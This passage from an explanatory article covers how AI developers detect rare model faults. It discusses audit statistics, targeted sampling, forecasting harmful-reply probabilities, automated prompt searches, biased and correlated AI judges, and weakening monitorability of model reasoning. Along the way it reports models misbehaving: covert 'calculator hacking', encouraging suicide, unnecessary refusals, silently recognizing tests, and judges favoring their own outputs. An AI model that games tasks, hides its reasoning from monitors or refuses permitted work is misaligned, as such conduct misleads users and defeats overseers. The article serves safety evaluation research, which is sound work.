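Some harms that OpenAI already tracks are this rare. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies. If a new fault had occurred in GPT-5.4 at that rate, the sample would have contained between five and six examples on average, with about a 6% chance of ten or more. Since OpenAI tracks extremist content at that rate, it would presumably want to know about an equally serious new fault.

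Testing for much rarer failures would require far larger samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Simulating one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one such failure. To rule it out under the rules of the GPT-5.4 test, OpenAI would have to audit about 200 million conversations.

The result also applies only to the two weeks and the types of ChatGPT traffic in the sample. A fault that appears when students prepare for exams in May, or when OpenAI connects the model to a new tool, could have been absent in March.

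### Does the audit find every fault that appears ten times?

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the audit never missing a fault with ten examples. The evidence for that assumption is OpenAI's retrospective test on calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues describe that behavior as relatively prevalent, and an audit that detects a common fault might still miss one that appears only ten times.

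Ten examples would also be easy to miss among the roughly 7,000 cases of known misleading behavior in a sample of this size. The audit would have to distinguish the ten from those cases, and a reviewer would have to agree that they formed a new type.

The next table shows how the threshold changes if the audit needs a different number of occurrences. The sample size, the limit of 10 new types and the 5% error budget stay the same.

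| Occurrences the audit needs | Expected occurrences required | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.86 |
| 50 | 70 | 10 |
| 100 | 128 | 18 |

Raising the limit on the number of new types from 10 to 100 would raise the threshold only from 2.86 to 3.4 per 100,000. The audit's sensitivity matters much more, so it is the first thing to check for anyone who doubts the result.

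A company could test that sensitivity by planting faults. Staff could invent 30 kinds of misbehavior, hide ten examples of each in real traffic, and have colleagues who don't know the list run the audit. If the audit found all 30, the company could be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of faults like these. Faults that nobody has thought of might be harder to recognize than the planted ones. But a test with 30 varied faults and ten examples of each would still give much stronger evidence than a test with one fairly common fault.

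### Looking more often where trouble is likely

A company can sample more heavily from conversations where it expects trouble instead of auditing 200 million random ones. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method, with a correction afterwards so that the extra sampling does not inflate the measured rate.

Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 replies, and that a low-compute filter marks 1% of replies as suspicious, including 80% of the faulty ones. A random sample of 100,000 replies would contain one faulty reply on average. A sample of the same size, with half taken from the suspicious replies and half from the rest, would contain, on average, about 40 faulty replies in the first half and 0.1 in the second.

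To estimate the overall rate, the company measures the rate in each group and weights it by that group's share of all traffic:

$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h\, \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the group's share of traffic, $n_h$ is the number of replies the company examined from it, and $k_h$ is the number of faults among them. With 40 faults in the suspicious half and none in the other, the estimate is 0.01 × 40/50,000, or 0.8 per 100,000, which is close to the true rate of 1 per 100,000.

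If the other half contains a single example, the estimate jumps to about 2.8, because that half represents 99% of all traffic and each case in it has a very large weight. Finding none there is only weakly reassuring, since zero cases in 50,000 replies is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 per 100,000. The method works well for faults roughly like those the filter was built to catch. For a fault that occurs mostly in replies the filter marks as safe, it does worse than a random sample of the same size.

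OpenAI has a tool for choosing what to examine, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". A logistic classifier can turn a conversation's embedding $e$ into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}},$$

where the $e$ at the base of the exponent is the usual mathematical constant and the classifier learns the weights $w$ and the number $b$ from labeled examples. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a reasoning model needs to read the conversation.

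The name suggests a repeated loop. A reasoning model might label a small batch of conversations, the logistic classifier might learn from those labels and score millions of others, and the reasoning model might then label the highest-scoring ones. Such a loop could find many more examples of a rare fault once it had a few. But it would tend to search near what it had already found, so it could miss a fault with a very different embedding. Faults would also be far more common in the chosen conversations than in ordinary traffic. A company could correct for this only if every conversation had some chance of being chosen and the company knew that chance.

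### Estimating the chance of one bad reply

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The rate of a fault in real use therefore depends on how often people send each prompt and how often that prompt produces the fault:

$$r = \sum_x P(x)\, p(x)$$

$P(x)$ is the share of real prompts that are $x$, and $p(x)$ is the chance that the model's reply to $x$ shows the fault. The fault rate in an audit of random traffic depends on both. Several other methods are more efficient because they estimate $p(x)$ for prompts that researchers choose, but this leaves $P(x)$ unknown.

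In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that have not yet appeared in a test. A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no harmful replies, but some of those prompts will have been more likely to produce one than others. The researchers measure each prompt's probability and use the highest ones to project how high the maximum will be among many more prompts.

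Researchers have found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability often follows a power law in the number of prompts. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros in the odds.

| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

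A developer who tested only the first 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful reply, but could infer from the trend that a larger release would include prompts that often produce one. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, after transforming them so that the power law becomes a straight line.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the share was 72%. A tenfold error is large, but a forecast that a prompt will succeed one time in 20 would still be a useful warning if the true rate were one in two.

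Small chances also add up even when no single prompt is especially likely to cause harm. If a million people each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance that at least one person gets a harmful reply is about 63%.

The method requires researchers to define a behavior before they can measure its probability. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble those in actual use. Jones and colleagues had a language model write their prompts, and they did not study what happens when users change what they ask. Developers could take prompts from past conversations instead, which would connect the forecast more closely to real use. But people who want to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it.

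Measuring $p(x)$ can itself take many samples. If a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in 10,000, 500 replies will usually contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this by creating deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful replies more often. They then correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling:

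$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{reply } i \text{ is harmful}] \times \frac{\Pr_{\text{original}}(\text{reply } i)}{\Pr_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{reply } i)}$$

If the unsafe version gives 50 harmful replies out of 500, and each is a thousand times less likely from the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. A developer can use it to judge how risky a given prompt is, but not whether anyone will send it.

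### Searching for prompts that trigger failures

Researchers can also search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In July 2026, the research lab Transluce released a public catalog of failures it found this way. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,300 patterns and over 175,000 transcripts from six models whose weights anyone can download.

They searched in two ways. One used access to a model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access. A judge checked each reply against detailed yes-or-no questions. People had to review and correct these questions over several rounds, because the search kept finding replies that passed them without showing the behavior. For example, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match.

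The results include failures that few people would have thought to test for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide in reply to a user who described what their medical care cost their family. The last failure could be catastrophic even if it happened once, so a developer does not need to know how often it happens before trying to fix it.

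Chowdhury and colleagues report rates for particular prompts, ranging from 1% of replies to nearly all. A fault that appears in half of the replies to a prompt sent in one of every billion conversations would occur once in two billion conversations. A fault that appears in 0.1% of replies to a type of prompt sent in 1% of conversations would occur once in 100,000. Ranking the faults by rate per prompt would put the first above the second, although users would meet the second 20,000 times as often.

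Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran a similar search on commercial models. Their tool, SURF, starts with a written description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It combines prompt features, such as a subject and a style of question, and has a language model write prompts with those features. A judge scores the replies from 0 to 100, and SURF favors the features that produced the highest scores. It typically tests 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, with about 15 searches in parallel.

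The search found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Many of the failures didn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. When the researchers rewrote each of the leading prompts 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version, the failures typically still occurred in tens of percent of replies.

All 75 prompts that SURF selected for GPT-5.1 produced unnecessary refusals, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. SURF keeps the prompts that score worst, so these figures show how easily the search found refusals, not how often ordinary users would encounter them. Jones and colleagues also warn that such a search can find behavior too rare to occur in practice and can miss other behavior by looking in the wrong place.

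A company can recover some of the missing information by writing a grader for each fault a search finds and running it on production traffic. If an accurate grader finds no cases in 700,000 random replies, the company can be 95% confident that the fault's rate is below about 0.43 per 100,000, roughly a seventh of OpenAI's threshold for new faults. The limit is lower because a grader can detect a known fault from a single case, while the audit is assumed to require ten cases to reveal an unfamiliar one.

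## What no reading of transcripts will show

If a grader finds no cases of a fault in 700,000 random replies, the fault is probably rare in the traffic the grader read. The result gives no information about other traffic, or about cases the grader can't recognize. Clustering and open-ended judges have the same limits, because they also work from transcripts. Transcripts contain only what the user and the model wrote, and they end before most of a conversation's consequences. A larger sample won't fix these problems, though companies have other ways to reduce some of them.

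### Conversations left out of the search

Both Anthropic's published clustering and OpenAI's deployment simulation leave out large kinds of traffic. The failures in the last column are possibilities, not findings.

| Traffic left out | Left out by | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | Tamkin and colleagues; Williams and colleagues | Errors in contracts or company accounts |
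| Apps that reach the model through the API | Both | Faults caused by an app's own instructions to the model |
| Customers whose data Anthropic may not retain | Tamkin and colleagues | Failures specific to those organizations' work |
| Temporary chats | Williams and colleagues | Bad advice on subjects that people want no record of |
| Conversations with attached files | Williams and colleagues | Misread documents, or obedience to instructions hidden in a file |
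| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models | Williams and colleagues | Unknown, since these users may differ from others in many ways |
| OpenAI's coding agent, Codex | Williams and colleagues, in the ChatGPT study | Deleted files or leaked passwords |

Anthropic's safety runs reach further than its published studies, because they include some API traffic.

A gap like this can hide a fairly common fault. Suppose that 10% of conversations include an attached file, and that a model invents a figure in one of every 500 replies about those files but never elsewhere. The overall rate would be 20 per 100,000, seven times the threshold that OpenAI calculated for its audit of GPT-5.4. The audit would still miss this fault, even with a sample ten times as large.

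Attached files should be the easiest gap to close, since Williams and colleagues left them out only because their software couldn't process them. OpenAI has partly covered coding agents in a separate study of about 120,000 Codex runs by its own employees. But those employees probably give a coding agent different tasks than a hospital's IT department would, so the study may not represent other customers well.

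Limits set by contracts and privacy choices are harder to overcome. Where its agreements allow, a company could run classifiers during business conversations and keep only the counts. This would measure known harms, but if a count rose, staff couldn't read the conversations to find out why. The company could also ask some business customers to volunteer their data, although a customer with something to hide would be unlikely to agree. Respecting the choice of users who have opted out means leaving their conversations out of the analysis.

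### When the judge is a relative of the model

Companies mostly use their own models to search their own traffic. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade replies from GPT-5 and its successors, and Anthropic used Claude to score conversations with Claude. A model used this way may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, or it may make the same mistakes it is supposed to find.

Favoritism is well documented. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

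$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the model that wrote it}.$$

If the other judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2. Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's bias score. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, and revealing them reduced the bias very slightly.

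A judge can also favor answers from its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models and never had a judge rate its own text. Answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, because text from the same family was easier for judges to predict. After adjusting for this, the link between family and support shrank by 61%.

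Both studies asked judges to compare answers. That isn't quite the same as deciding whether a reply breaks a rule, so a safety grader's bias could be larger or smaller than the studies found.

For discovering new faults, shared mistakes are a bigger worry than favoritism. If a model tells someone that a poisonous houseplant is safe for cats, a judge that learned the same error will report no fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect on questions with known answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answers themselves. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially models from the judge's own company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that, across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to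 them.

A judge can catch some faults without relying on knowledge it shares with the assistant. For example, it can recognize that an assistant has never owned a garden hose, or that the assistant promised a file at noon and later admitted it couldn't make one. Judges related to the assistant are probably weakest on plausible factual errors and on matters of taste, such as how much praise is too much.

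### Would a judge from another company help?

Adding a second model as a judge would help less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of the pairs if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8%, so the second judge would repeat roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes.

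Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three it comes to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with each other (0.42 against 0.40). It isn't clear why, though similar training data would be an obvious suspect.

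Smaller open-weight models made mistakes largely unrelated to those of the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. A company can also run them on its own computers instead of sending users' conversations to a competitor. But they are weak judges, choosing the better reply only about two-thirds of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. On 300 safety-related pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the three leading models, but that is a difference of ten pairs and could easily be luck.

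A different kind of program may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built specifically to make judgments. Their errors were correlated, and the language models also made nearly all the errors that one of the specialized models made with confidence.

The most dependable fix is a set of examples that people have labeled. Staff can use it to measure which mistakes each judge makes and which ones the judges share, then correct the estimates. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to prompts about risks to children, using a panel of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI calibrated with ratings from parents and clinicians. But when a second parent rated some of the same replies, the two parents agreed only 78% of the time. Labeled examples also work only for faults that people can recognize.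 If the labelers and the judges all think the houseplant is harmless, the labels will be wrong too.

### What the user meant and what happened next

A transcript contains a request but often not the reason for it. Someone who asks for a polite letter telling customers that their supplier has a new bank account may be the supplier's bookkeeper or a thief who wants the next payment. A thief could also use assistants from three different companies, one to write the letter, another to list the supplier's customers and a third to design the letterhead, so that each company sees only one ordinary request.

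Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio's fundamental limitations include users misrepresenting what they want and spreading a harmful project over several models. A more capable judge might detect a suspicious detail in the letter, but it can't read a conversation on another company's service. People do plan around these boundaries. The platform for life-science researchers, for example, was set up to use a competitor's model for requests Claude refused.

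Companies can partly fix this by sharing warnings. OpenAI's tip about a banned user, for example, led Anthropic to the political tweets in Kenya. But a company can share a warning only after someone becomes suspicious. To search for unknown patterns across services, companies would have to pool ordinary conversations, and the loss of privacy would be hard to justify.

The effects of a reply are often just as hard to see. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicenter was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The judge flagged the error because the user kept objecting and the sources were out of date. If the user had accepted the first answer and left, the reply might have looked correct. Even with the objections, the transcript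 doesn't show whether the wrong answer led anyone to do something dangerous.

The same uncertainty applies to most advice. A user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may follow the answer, ignore it or call a doctor, and usually doesn't come back to say what they did.

Companies could learn more by contacting a random sample of users a week later and asking whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. The results could be skewed, because people who had a bad experience may be more or less likely to reply. Suppose 2% of users came to harm. The survey would show 3.9% if they replied twice as often as everyone else, and 1% if they replied half as often. Some people also wouldn't know that the assistant had misled them.

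Randomized trials avoid some of these problems by comparing people assigned at random to different versions of an assistant. OpenAI's trial with MIT measured loneliness and dependence this way. But researchers must choose what to measure before a trial starts, so a trial, like a predefined classifier, can miss an effect nobody thought to measure.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Judges can find some kinds of deception only by comparing a model's reply with its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that this works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. They think it generally does now but don't expect this to hold for every future model.

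In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that written reasoning was becoming less dependable. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. All the methods for finding unexpected model behavior are vulnerable to this, because a grader can't compare a reply with reasoning that is missing from the transcript, and a clustering system can't group that reasoning.

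One response is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as increasingly urgent for Anthropic, because more of a model's thinking may not appear in its output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary language. One model turns the activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which encourages the first model to put useful information into the description. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that Claude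 had sometimes recognized a test without saying so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Since the descriptions are text, a company could in principle cluster them, or give them to an open-ended judge, to look for patterns that nobody had listed. But the tool rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true. Both of its models also start as copies of the model they examine, so they could have a problem similar to that of a judge related to the model it judges.

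### What outsiders can check

These methods' developers never offered them as a complete answer. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent, and that companies should use it alongside surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world effects. Williams and colleagues likewise want developers to use deployment simulation together with conventional tests. Reports from users and their families can also complement these methods, as the early complaints about delusions showed.

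That reply is a convincing defense of the methods, but it helps users only if someone does the complementary work. Outsiders can run surveys and collect incident reports without a company's help, but they usually can't check those reports against production traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this traffic is the strongest evidence and that only developers have access to it.

Public conversations are a partial substitute. The WildChat conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Williams and colleagues replayed them with newer models, the results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

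Outsiders also usually lack the model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in estimating rates of misaligned behavior from WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. This is mildly encouraging for outside auditors, although Williams and colleagues expect the reasoning to matter more for some faults than for others. They also tested WildChat as a stand-in only for ChatGPT traffic. It may work less well for other companies' models, and its chats reveal little about how agents behave when they edit files and run programs.

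Some outside researchers have had closer access. But the three groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot saw only aggregated results, so they couldn't read the conversations in a strange cluster. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. It reports that a first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.
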